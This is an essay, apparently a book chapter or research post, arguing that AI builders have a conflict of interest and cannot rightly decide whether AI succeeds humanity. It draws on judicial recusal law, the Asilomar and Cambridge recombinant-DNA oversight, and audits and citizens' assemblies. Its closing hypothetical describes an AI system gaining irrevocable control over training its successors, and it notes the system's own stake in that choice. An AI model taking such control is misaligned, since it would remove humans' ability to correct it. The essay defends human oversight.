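AI builders can object that everyone has a stake in whether AI succeeds humanity. In *Tumey v. Ohio*, a $12 fee was enough to disqualify a mayor from judging a case. People voting on whether machines should replace humanity have a much larger stake, since their own lives and their children's lives depend on the result. The builders can argue that if having a stake disqualifies someone, humanity should be the last to decide on its own replacement.

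Giving the question to an AI would not remove the conflict of interest, since the AI would be deciding whether AI should govern. If a conflict of interest disqualifies both humans and AIs, nobody is left to decide, and a rule that excludes everyone gives no reason to exclude builders in particular.

The same difficulty arises in constitutional law. Vermeule recounts how Justice Joseph Story responded in 1816 to the worry that federal judges would be ruling on the extent of their own power. Story answered, in effect, that someone must have the last word, and that if federal judges did not have it, state judges would be ruling on the extent of theirs. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues more generally that whichever institution has the final say is also ruling on whether its own view is acceptable. Vermeule thinks that in such cases the rule against judging one's own cause conflicts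 with itself, so the decider has to be chosen on other grounds.

### Governments, rivals and critics

The builder can object that the people most likely to take his place also have a stake in the decision. Governments want their own countries to lead in AI. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race". A minister judging a handover to an AI built in her own country would have an interest much like a founder's. She would also want to keep her job, which a handover might abolish, so her interests could conflict.

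Rival companies gain when a regulator stops the leader, and the executives who denounced handover in November 2026 sell competing products.

Critics have stakes too. The staff of a group that campaigns against superhuman AI would need new jobs if everyone came to agree that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have staked their reputations on the prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found one such campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He would profit if Anthropic prospered, and a disaster there would prove his warnings right.

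Most critics have far less money at stake than a founder, but Chief Justice Castille was disqualified because he had once approved the prosecution, not because of money. The standard that would exclude Sutton from judging a proposal for succession would also exclude Yudkowsky and Soares. The builder is right about this, but less right if he concludes that critics are asking for the power he is being refused. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Such a ban would settle the matter for a while, but the institute would not decide when it ends.

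### Bernard Williams and the charge of speciesism

Successionists can add that humans who decided in their own favour would be bigoted as well as self-interested. Page made this charge when he called Musk a "speciesist", implying that preferring one's own species is like racism.

The philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge, with animals rather than AI in mind, in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death. In the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he describes the critics' view as an "attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". A philosophy teacher's critical notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, set out his reasoning. Williams held that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. People who rush to save someone from a burning building, knowing only that a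 human is inside, need only believe that humans matter more to them, not that humans matter more in the scheme of things. Williams remarked that it is hardly surprising that humans matter more to them.

He then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted visitors from space who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He thought the only question left to ask at that point was "Which side are you on?" The successionist proposes almost exactly this scenario, with AI systems in place of the visitors.

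The teacher who wrote the notes was not persuaded. Loyalty to one's own race is also loyalty to "one of us", so Williams still has to explain which loyalties are acceptable. A person can also judge, from an entirely human point of view, that suffering is bad whoever suffers. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* against similar complaints from the philosophers Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, including Savulescu's that species membership is morally arbitrary.

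The objection about race seems to me the hardest to answer. A racist who drops his theories about ability and says he simply likes his own kind has fewer false beliefs, but he is not much better. Williams did not think the human prejudice excused cruelty to animals, so he accepted that the interests of outsiders place some limit on that prejudice.

His argument does help with the narrower question of standing. Deciding whether humans or machines are worth more would require a judge who is neutral between them, and there may be no such judge. But humans don't need one to say whether they agree to step aside. Even if a builder who has sided with the machines has an excellent case, he can't consent on humanity's behalf, just as a solicitor acting for the buyer can't sign for the seller.

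### Refusing consent

In 1993 a patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg below the knee. A surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at no better than 15 per cent. The patient had schizophrenia and believed that he had had an international career in medicine. The High Court found that he nevertheless understood the choice, and it forbade the hospital to amputate without his written consent. (Lesser treatment averted the immediate danger.)

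Nobody could have had a greater interest in the decision than this man, and the court did not ask whether he was impartial. Surgeons need a patient's permission to operate, which the patient is free to refuse. According to this reply to the objection, humanity is in the patient's position. It would be refusing something that builders propose to do to it, not judging a dispute between itself and AI. The own-cause rule would not apply, because it restricts people who decide for others.

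Unlike a single patient, however, humanity is made up of many people who may disagree. If a company planned to kill people and replace them with machines, each person could refuse for herself, and no majority could consent on her behalf. Handing power to AI is more like changing a constitution or adding fluoride to a town's water, because either decision binds the people who wanted the other. A woman dying of a disease that an AI government might cure could complain that she was dying because her neighbours had refused. And if people freely had fewer children over several centuries until there were none, nobody would have overridden anyone's refusal. The reply is therefore strong against violent replacement and weaker against handover, and it barely applies to a voluntary decline.

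Slavery is a more serious counterexample. Slaveholders in the British Caribbean refused abolition, and they too could have said they were only withholding consent to a loss. They had no rightful veto, because the people they enslaved had claims to their own bodies and labour. Parliament nevertheless treated their agreement as something to buy. Under the Act of 1833 it paid the slaveholders £20 million and gave the enslaved nothing, and most of those it freed had to keep working for years as unpaid "apprentices". A slaveholder's refusal kept other people in bondage, unlike the Broadmoor patient's, which left the surgeon free to go.

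Whether humanity resembles the patient or the slaveholder depends on whether AI systems have claims of their own. If they experience nothing and have no interests, refusing succession can wrong only the humans who wanted it. If some systems can suffer, people might owe them a great deal, perhaps including freedom from ownership. But enslaved people could demand freedom, compensation and equal standing from their masters, not their masters' extinction or permanent rule over them. Similar claims would support emancipating AI systems, which is much less than letting them succeed humanity.

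Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) that digital minds could copy themselves much faster than people have children. If each copy had a vote, people who had agreed only to equality could soon become a tiny minority. This is a problem for anyone who thinks such minds deserve the vote. But the number of copies would depend partly on what builders chose to run, so builders could create the claims that were supposed to override everyone else's refusal.

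Some successionists appeal instead to the vast numbers of happy minds that would exist after humanity. If people refuse to be replaced, those minds will never exist, so it is hard to say whom the refusal wrongs. Someone can think these minds would make the world better and still deny that they have a claim on us to create them. A couple who decide against a fourth child have not wronged that child. The consent reply therefore holds against replacement unless existing AI systems have claims that only humanity's disappearance could satisfy, and I can't think of a plausible claim of that kind.

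### How stakes differ

The objection that everyone is an interested party conflates widely shared interests with private ones. Courts let judges who pay income tax hear tax cases because almost everyone pays it, so the interest does not set the judges apart from other people. The wish to stay alive is similarly shared, but an AI builder may also have $21 billion in shares or a life's work to vindicate. Only private interests like these give him a reason to favour something that would be bad for everyone else.

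People with opposed private interests may also correct one another's errors. Suppose the true chance that a system causes a disaster is 10 per cent, and three builders put it at 6 per cent and three critics at 14. The average of their estimates is exactly right. Averaging only works this way when the errors are in opposite directions. If all six leave out harm to machine minds because none of them has taken it seriously, the average will leave it out too. Opposed interests can improve a human panel's judgement of risk, but they don't correct prejudices that humans share, so this reply doesn't answer the charge of speciesism.

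Vermeule illustrates opposed interests with local tennis tournaments. The early rounds often have no referee, and each player calls the balls that land on her own side. Both have a reason to be fair, because a player who cheats can expect the other to do the same. But Vermeule calls the arrangement highly fragile, because the calls become more self-serving as the match nears its end and fewer points remain on which to retaliate.

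Companies and governments that watch one another may behave well because each fears how the others would respond. But whoever decided on a permanent handover to AI would have little to fear from the others afterwards.

For interested parties to check one another, their interests must also conflict on the question being decided. Two companies racing to build the same system disagree about which of them should win, but both want to build it, and their rivalry makes them hurry. Madison hoped that ambition would counteract ambition in government. Vermeule doubts that it will even there, since nothing guarantees that officials will defend their institution rather than themselves or their party, or that the contest will produce any public good. Critics and AI companies are better placed to check one another than two AI companies are, though their resources are far from equal.

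### Keeping the choice open

Humanity can decline succession this year and still accept it next year, but it can't undo permanent succession. An interested party who wrongly keeps things as they are therefore does less damage than one who wrongly accepts succession.

Courts sometimes rely on a default of this kind. When too few U.S. Supreme Court justices can hear a case, the lower court's ruling usually stands but sets no precedent. Humanity could likewise stay in charge for now without deciding that humans should govern forever.

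The value of waiting depends on what people would learn in the meantime. Suppose a permanent handover has a 60 per cent chance of being good, worth 10 units, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, worth −10. Handing over now is worth 2 units on average. Now suppose people could wait twenty years, lose 1 unit through the delay, and find out for certain which it was. They would hand over only if it was good, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5 units on average. Waiting would be the better choice if they lost less than 4 units by it. If they learned nothing in the twenty years, they would face the same gamble and would have lost 1 unit through the delay.

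A successionist can fairly say that waiting does substantial harm. About 60 million people die every year, and a wise AI might save many of them. If AI systems are already suffering, delay prolongs their suffering too. British abolitionists heard for decades, from people who were not enslaved, that emancipation should come gradually. The case for waiting is therefore weakest where delay prolongs an existing wrong. Even then, people can end a particular wrong without permanently handing control to AI.

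The status quo could also become permanent. A government that used its control of AI to make itself impossible to remove would take away the choice as surely as a handover to AI would, even if every official were human.

### Judges who ruled on their own pay

Between 1976 and 1979, Congress stopped or reduced four annual pay rises for senior officials, including federal judges. Thirteen district judges sued, relying on a clause of the Constitution that forbids Congress to lower a judge's pay while he is in office. An interested judge normally hands the case to a colleague, and a statute lets the Chief Justice send some appeals to a lower court if all the justices must withdraw. Neither step would have helped here, because every federal judge had the same interest in the outcome.

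In *United States v. Will* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether Congress could cancel pay rises for federal judges, including the justices. They heard the case under the rule of necessity, which lets an interested judge decide when no disinterested one exists. They traced the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford could judge a case to which he was a party because nobody had provided for another judge. Without the rule, they reasoned, some litigants would have no court to go to, and the public might never get an answer. The judges won for two of the four years in dispute and lost for the other two, because in those years Congress had acted before the rises took effect.

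Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary. Perhaps a case should go unheard if nobody can hear it fairly. American judges already refuse cases for many other reasons, and it is odd to insist, in the name of fairness, on a forum biased towards the claimants. The only plausible defence he finds is that such lawsuits protect judges from political retaliation, which benefits everyone. On that view, the justices needed a public benefit to justify sitting, because the absence of another judge was not enough.

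Courts with a conflict of interest have often looked hard for another judge before hearing a case themselves. In 1925 every member of the Texas Supreme Court belonged to a fraternal society that had a case before it, so the governor appointed three women to hear it. In 1978 the whole Delaware Supreme Court had a conflict of interest in a case, and the governor declined to appoint substitutes because he wanted the legislature to solve the problem. The court waited, but set a date on which it would hear the case itself if the problem remained unsolved.

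A shortage of time or money does not amount to necessity. The Supreme Court of Nauru's *SOS 011 v Republic* (2018) concerned a refugee tribunal that reheard a man's claim with the same presiding member who had disbelieved him the first time. The tribunal had nine members, and its head explained that finding three new ones would have been costly and inconvenient. The judge held that this did not establish necessity, although the man lost because his lawyers had not objected in time. The judge also quoted an Australian judge's 1990 statement that the rule of necessity must not cause "positive and substantial injustice" and applies only as far as necessity justifies. A blog post on an American workers' compensation case, *the rule of necessity* (2020), describes a commissioner who rejoined a case to break a tie, when waiting a few days for a new commissioner to take office might have made the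 rule unnecessary.

### Trading impartiality for other things

Without claiming necessity, a builder can argue, as Vermeule does, that impartiality is one value among several and that people sensibly give up some of it to get something else. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then judge them, although Coke had condemned a similar arrangement in Dr Bonham's Case. The Court did so partly because modern government depends on such bodies. Vermeule also argues that people with a stake work harder at finding things out, and that some decisions cannot wait. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon rebels on the ground that "the loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal".

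The objection that everyone is an interested party is fair, and repeating the maxim that no one should judge their own case does not answer it. Vermeule asks for a comparison of the biases and benefits of every available decider, and builders do have knowledge that most legislators lack. But others can use that knowledge by consulting builders, without letting them decide.

Vermeule's examples also include what he calls substitute protections. A court could review the medical board's decision to suspend a licence. The drafters of the Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. James Wilson accepted that a president could pardon traitors because Congress could impeach a president who had joined them. These protections limit the damage from biased decisions. A permanent handover might leave none of them, so applying Vermeule's approach to AI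 builders leads to much the same conclusion as the rule he criticises.

### The plea that someone less careful would decide

Builders seldom claim to be impartial and more often argue that if they hold back, someone less careful will go ahead. Alexander's "plan C" depends on this argument, which is older than most of the companies. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that, if people were going to develop AI anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first."

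The objection resembles the rule of necessity, but the justices in *Will* had a public duty to decide cases, and no disinterested judge was available. Nobody has given AI companies a duty to decide on succession. Nor could a judge who owned shares in the defendant keep the case by arguing that another judge had a worse conflict. Legislatures and international bodies exist, and their slowness is closer to the inconvenience in Nauru than to the situation in *Will*.

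Still, a slow legislature is little use if a reckless company will act next week, so the plea could sometimes be true. But a builder could too easily convince himself that it was. Suppose he values a world in which nobody hands over at 10 units, his own careful handover at 4, and a rival's careless one at 0, and that going first would prevent the rival's. He should hold back unless he thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to go ahead. If he instead thinks the careless handover would be a catastrophe, worth −100, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. The worse he thinks the rival's handover would be, the less evidence he needs that it will happen. Two companies that distrusted each other could both pass this test, each citing the other as its reason to go first. The people making these estimates would also have a stake in the answer.

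Under the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, partly because Hungary had helped to cause the situation. The leading AI builders have likewise helped to create the competition they face. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. People who left OpenAI, many of them concerned about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each company was founded in response to rivals its founders did not trust, and it gave those rivals more competition to worry about.

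Not every builder contributed equally to the AI race. An engineer who joined recently did little to start it. A founder who did a great deal to start it may still be the only person able to stop something terrible. That founder should help to stop it, but helping would not entitle them to decide whether AI succeeds humanity.

Even an emergency justifies only the actions it requires. In 1949 a court in British Columbia ordered a surgeon to pay damages for tying a woman's fallopian tubes without her consent. He had found tumours in her womb while delivering her baby by caesarean section, and he wanted to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. He may well have been right about the dangers, but he was liable because the decision could have waited until she woke up.

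By the same reasoning, a careful company that had to act against a reckless rival could justify blocking the rival's system, or at most holding some power for a short time, but not deciding permanently who should govern. Even temporary power would be dangerous, because the company would decide when the emergency had ended unless it had given that decision to somebody else before taking control. Roman dictators traditionally held emergency powers for no more than six months, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

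## What disqualification would require in practice

AI builders who are barred from deciding whether AI succeeds humanity could still have other roles, just as a judge who owns shares in a railway may not try a claim against it but may give evidence if she saw the train derail. These roles would be mostly the same whether the builders were barred for conflicts of interest or for unrepresentative values.

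| Role | Argument from stake | Argument from unrepresentativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Giving evidence | Allowed, if others can check it | Allowed |
| Proposing | Allowed, if others can propose alternatives | Allowed, if others can propose alternatives |
| Advising | Allowed in public, not in private deliberations | Allowed on facts; on values, one opinion among many |
| Voting in a referendum | Allowed | Allowed |
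| Voting on a panel that decides for others | Forbidden to anyone with a private stake | Allowed in proportion to their numbers |
| Having the last word | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The condition on proposals matters because, without it, a company could get its way by choosing the options on the ballot. If the only options were handover to its AI now or to the same AI in five years, it would hardly matter who voted.

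The arguments from unrepresentativeness and from stake have different implications for a panel chosen by lot. If organisers drew a thousand people from the whole world, the chance of picking even one of Anthropic's 5,300 or so staff would be less than one in a thousand. If they did pick one, she could serve under the argument from unrepresentativeness, since one builder in a thousand does not skew the panel, but under the argument from stake they would have to exclude her because of her shares.

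### Stopping without permission

A builder may stop or delay its own system without anyone's permission. The own-cause rule applies to choices that bind people who cannot opt out, and declining to train a model binds nobody. People keep what they already have, other companies can go ahead, and the builder can start again later.

Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026 fits this description. Nobody outside the company lost anything they already had. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers kept the models they already used and that more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment and related work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary.

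The six-week delay may have deprived some people of medical treatment they would otherwise have received. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If it also put off medical advances by two days, and those advances would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths a year, about 33,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. If the whole field lost six weeks, the figure would be about 690,000.

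These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that restraint can have victims. They do not show that a company needs permission for it. When a drug maker halts production to look for contamination, patients may also die. Patients could fairly complain if the company did this carelessly, but they have no right to make it skip the check. The asymmetry is about who may decide, so a company can have the right to delay and still be making a mistake.

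It also has limits. A company that suddenly switched off a system hospitals depended on would harm patients. One that withheld a powerful model from the public but kept using it internally would gain power over everyone else. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each frontier model for capabilities research, which briefly restricts part of that internal use.

Being free to stop developing AI does not make its builders free to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He may be right, but he is giving a reason for imposing a risk on other people, and they can ask who authorised him to act on it.

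Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. When Anthropic slowed some of its work earlier in the autumn, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. If a company's pause doesn't meet that standard, other people can't rely on it to protect them.

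### Disclosure, divestment and insiders on the board

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest. Anthropic's filing for its public offering revealed what its founders own and how they vote, but it did not remove Amodei's interest. Experiments also suggest that disclosing a conflict can make advice worse.

Divestment goes further, because it removes the financial interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and Lichtenberg reports that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A trustee can therefore vote for directors who would slow the company down without losing money, though giving up stock doesn't change her values. Anthropic also chose the first trustees in 2023 and let trustees elect their successors, which recalls the worry in *Caperton* about a party choosing its own judge. The trust's powers can be amended, and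 the founders still control most other shareholder votes.

A company can also put a critic on its board. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 to serve on its Safety and Security Committee. He is an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first Anthropic trustees. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three.

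Someone with Christiano's background can notice what is missing from a risk report, which most directors can't. But he has a duty to the organisation he oversees, that organisation owns a large part of the business, and his colleagues can outvote him. He is also no more typical of the public than the researchers he supervises. Christiano himself wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

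### Auditors whom the companies hire

Outside auditors could help the public do that. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January, and the companies also aim to convene an independent board committee by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

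An auditor with good access would end the company's exclusive control of the evidence. But the company would still be the auditor's client, and accountants in the experiments on bias favored their clients even when those clients were imaginary.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, raises a similar problem with Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the staff beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers matched the salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check.

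A regulator could meet much of this objection by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy on the whole industry. Even then, an auditor could establish only whether a system behaves as the company claims. The auditor would have no more authority than the company to decide whether the system should govern anyone, because that is a question of values.

### Scientists at Asilomar, residents in Cambridge

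Biologists faced a related problem in the 1970s, after they learned to join genes from different species and copy them inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. In 1971 Robert Pollack, her teacher on a summer course, called Berg to object, and Mertz dropped the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). In 1974 many of the field's leaders agreed to postpone some of the riskier work.

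About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on terms for resuming recombinant DNA research. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health soon after the meeting, describes the biologists' belief in the "right of internal regulation" as the central theme of the controversy.

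The biologists were entitled to stop without asking anyone, but when they decided how to resume, they also chose a level of risk for laboratory cleaners and neighbours who had not been invited. Some of their colleagues also had money at stake. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months before the conference, and one of the conference's organisers, Berg, knew about the plan. Yi adds that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the rules in the commercial race to clone the insulin gene.

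The NIH turned the terms into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory security from P1 to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), it had placed a classified notice in a local paper about a grant to "renovate" space, without mentioning recombinant DNA. A newspaper exposé alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also asked for a review board.

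James Sullivan, the city manager, explained why he had turned down two obvious ways to fill the board (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought that on a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. He rejected a board of scientists because it would be hard to find any who understood the subject and had no "preconceived views" on it. He also mentioned the problem of scientists with a "self interest" in the experiments controlling them. His two concerns about scientists match the legal rules against prejudgement and against judging one's own cause, though he cited no court.

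Sullivan picked the nine residents himself. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists them as the city's health commissioner, a specialist in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University. Three of the nine worked in medicine and two had sat on the council, so they were hardly a cross-section of Cambridge, but none was there as a molecular biologist.

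Sullivan asked the residents only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. They could question officials, request laboratory plans and, with his approval, hire consultants. In Scheffler's account, they acted as a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". They were given two months to report but took about five. Scientists gave evidence, the residents weighed it and made recommendations, and elected councillors made the final decision.

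In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions. Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually* that the most important precaution was to use a strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a colleague who supported it, both praised the board's work. In February the council passed an ordinance that allowed P3 work, banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own biohazard committees. According to the National Library of Medicine, the universities' committees had to include representatives of laboratory technicians.

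Keeping the interested scientists off the board therefore did not stop their project. The board reported that, because its members came from outside science, the fear of universities losing funds or researchers "was never an issue" in its deliberations. This is the board's assessment of itself, but nothing in its recommendations contradicts it.

The precedent is weaker on questions of value. The board said the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its charge, and the questions about succession are largely philosophical. The board also had no authority outside the city. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist, avoided the delay by doing his gene-cloning experiments in Britain. If one country's citizens refused a handover, a company could try to arrange it in another.

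Oversight can easily lapse, as the city's later experience shows. In 1978 the city repealed its rules by accident, and the mistake came to light only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory there. Biogen helped to revive the rules because it wanted a stable arrangement. By 1982 the city had a financial interest of its own, and Vellucci was thinking of jobs and taxes when he spoke privately to another company's chief executive before a vote on its laboratory. He said, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company there.

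### Who chooses the assembly's question

Cambridge's city manager chose the board's members, whereas the organisers of a citizens' assembly draw its members by lot. In early 2024 the Belgian government, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 randomly selected people over three weekends to discuss how the EU should deal with AI. The lottery limited the government's influence over who took part, but the government still chose the subject and was free to ignore the advice.

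Companies have sponsored similar exercises. In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum in which more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. The same year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote online on rules for a chatbot and let them add their own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. This was closer to an interactive survey than to an assembly, because the participants did not meet to deliberate. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave.

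These experiments let outsiders influence some real choices, and Anthropic gave its participants more freedom than most pollsters do. But each time the companies chose the subject, which was how an AI product should behave. Meta and Anthropic did not ask their participants whether to build more powerful systems or when to stop. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) points out that OpenAI's published principles call for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. A company could keep such a promise on every subject except succession. An assembly could guard against this if it had the right to rewrite its question and its funder had no stake in the answer.

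### A company that wants to give up control of training

Suppose a leading AI company proposes to give one of its systems irrevocable authority to direct the training of all its successors. The system would choose what later models are rewarded for and so, in time, what they value. The directors expect this to cut the time needed for each new model from twelve months to four.

If governments and businesses everywhere depend on the company's models, this nominal research decision would give the system lasting influence over how societies run, and nobody could correct the system later. That makes the proposal a step towards handover, and it binds people who can't opt out. The same proposal from a maker of chess programs would bind only the company.

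Almost everyone at the company who might decide has an interest in the outcome. The chief executive and the directors own shares that would rise if the company outpaced its rivals. The head of training has no shares left, but she has spent fifteen years on the system. One senior researcher has published essays arguing that AI should govern. The system may also have an interest, since it would be choosing its successors, so its recommendation should not settle the matter either.

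Under *Dimes*, the shares alone would disqualify the chief executive and the directors. The others would have to pass the apparent-bias test. A fair-minded observer who knew the facts would see a real possibility that the head of training, however honest, could not judge her life's work impartially, and would say the same of the essayist. An auditor who hoped the company would renew his contract would probably fail too. A trustee with no stock or other ties to the company might pass, but she would still have no authority over people outside it.

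The directors argue that they have to act because a less careful rival may do the same thing within months. But a legislature could make the decision instead, and the threat of a rival doesn't explain why the authority has to be irrevocable. If people kept the power to withdraw it and spent two weeks reviewing each new model before the system trained the next, each model would take four and a half months instead of four, still far less than twelve. Making the authority irrevocable would save the company two weeks per model, and Anthropic has already said it will wait that long before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

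Selling the directors' shares would not remove their other conflicts of interest, and disclosing the conflicts would not remove any of them. Auditors chosen and paid by a regulator could investigate the factual questions, such as whether earlier models had kept the values people tried to give them. An assembly chosen by lot and free to rewrite the company's question could then consider whether people should accept the arrangement, and a legislature could act on its advice. The legislature could license the revocable version of the arrangement and cancel the licence if it went badly, but it could not approve the irrevocable version for people in other countries, and no existing body clearly has the authority to do that. The company would have to give up irrevocability, which it could do immediately and without anyone's permission.
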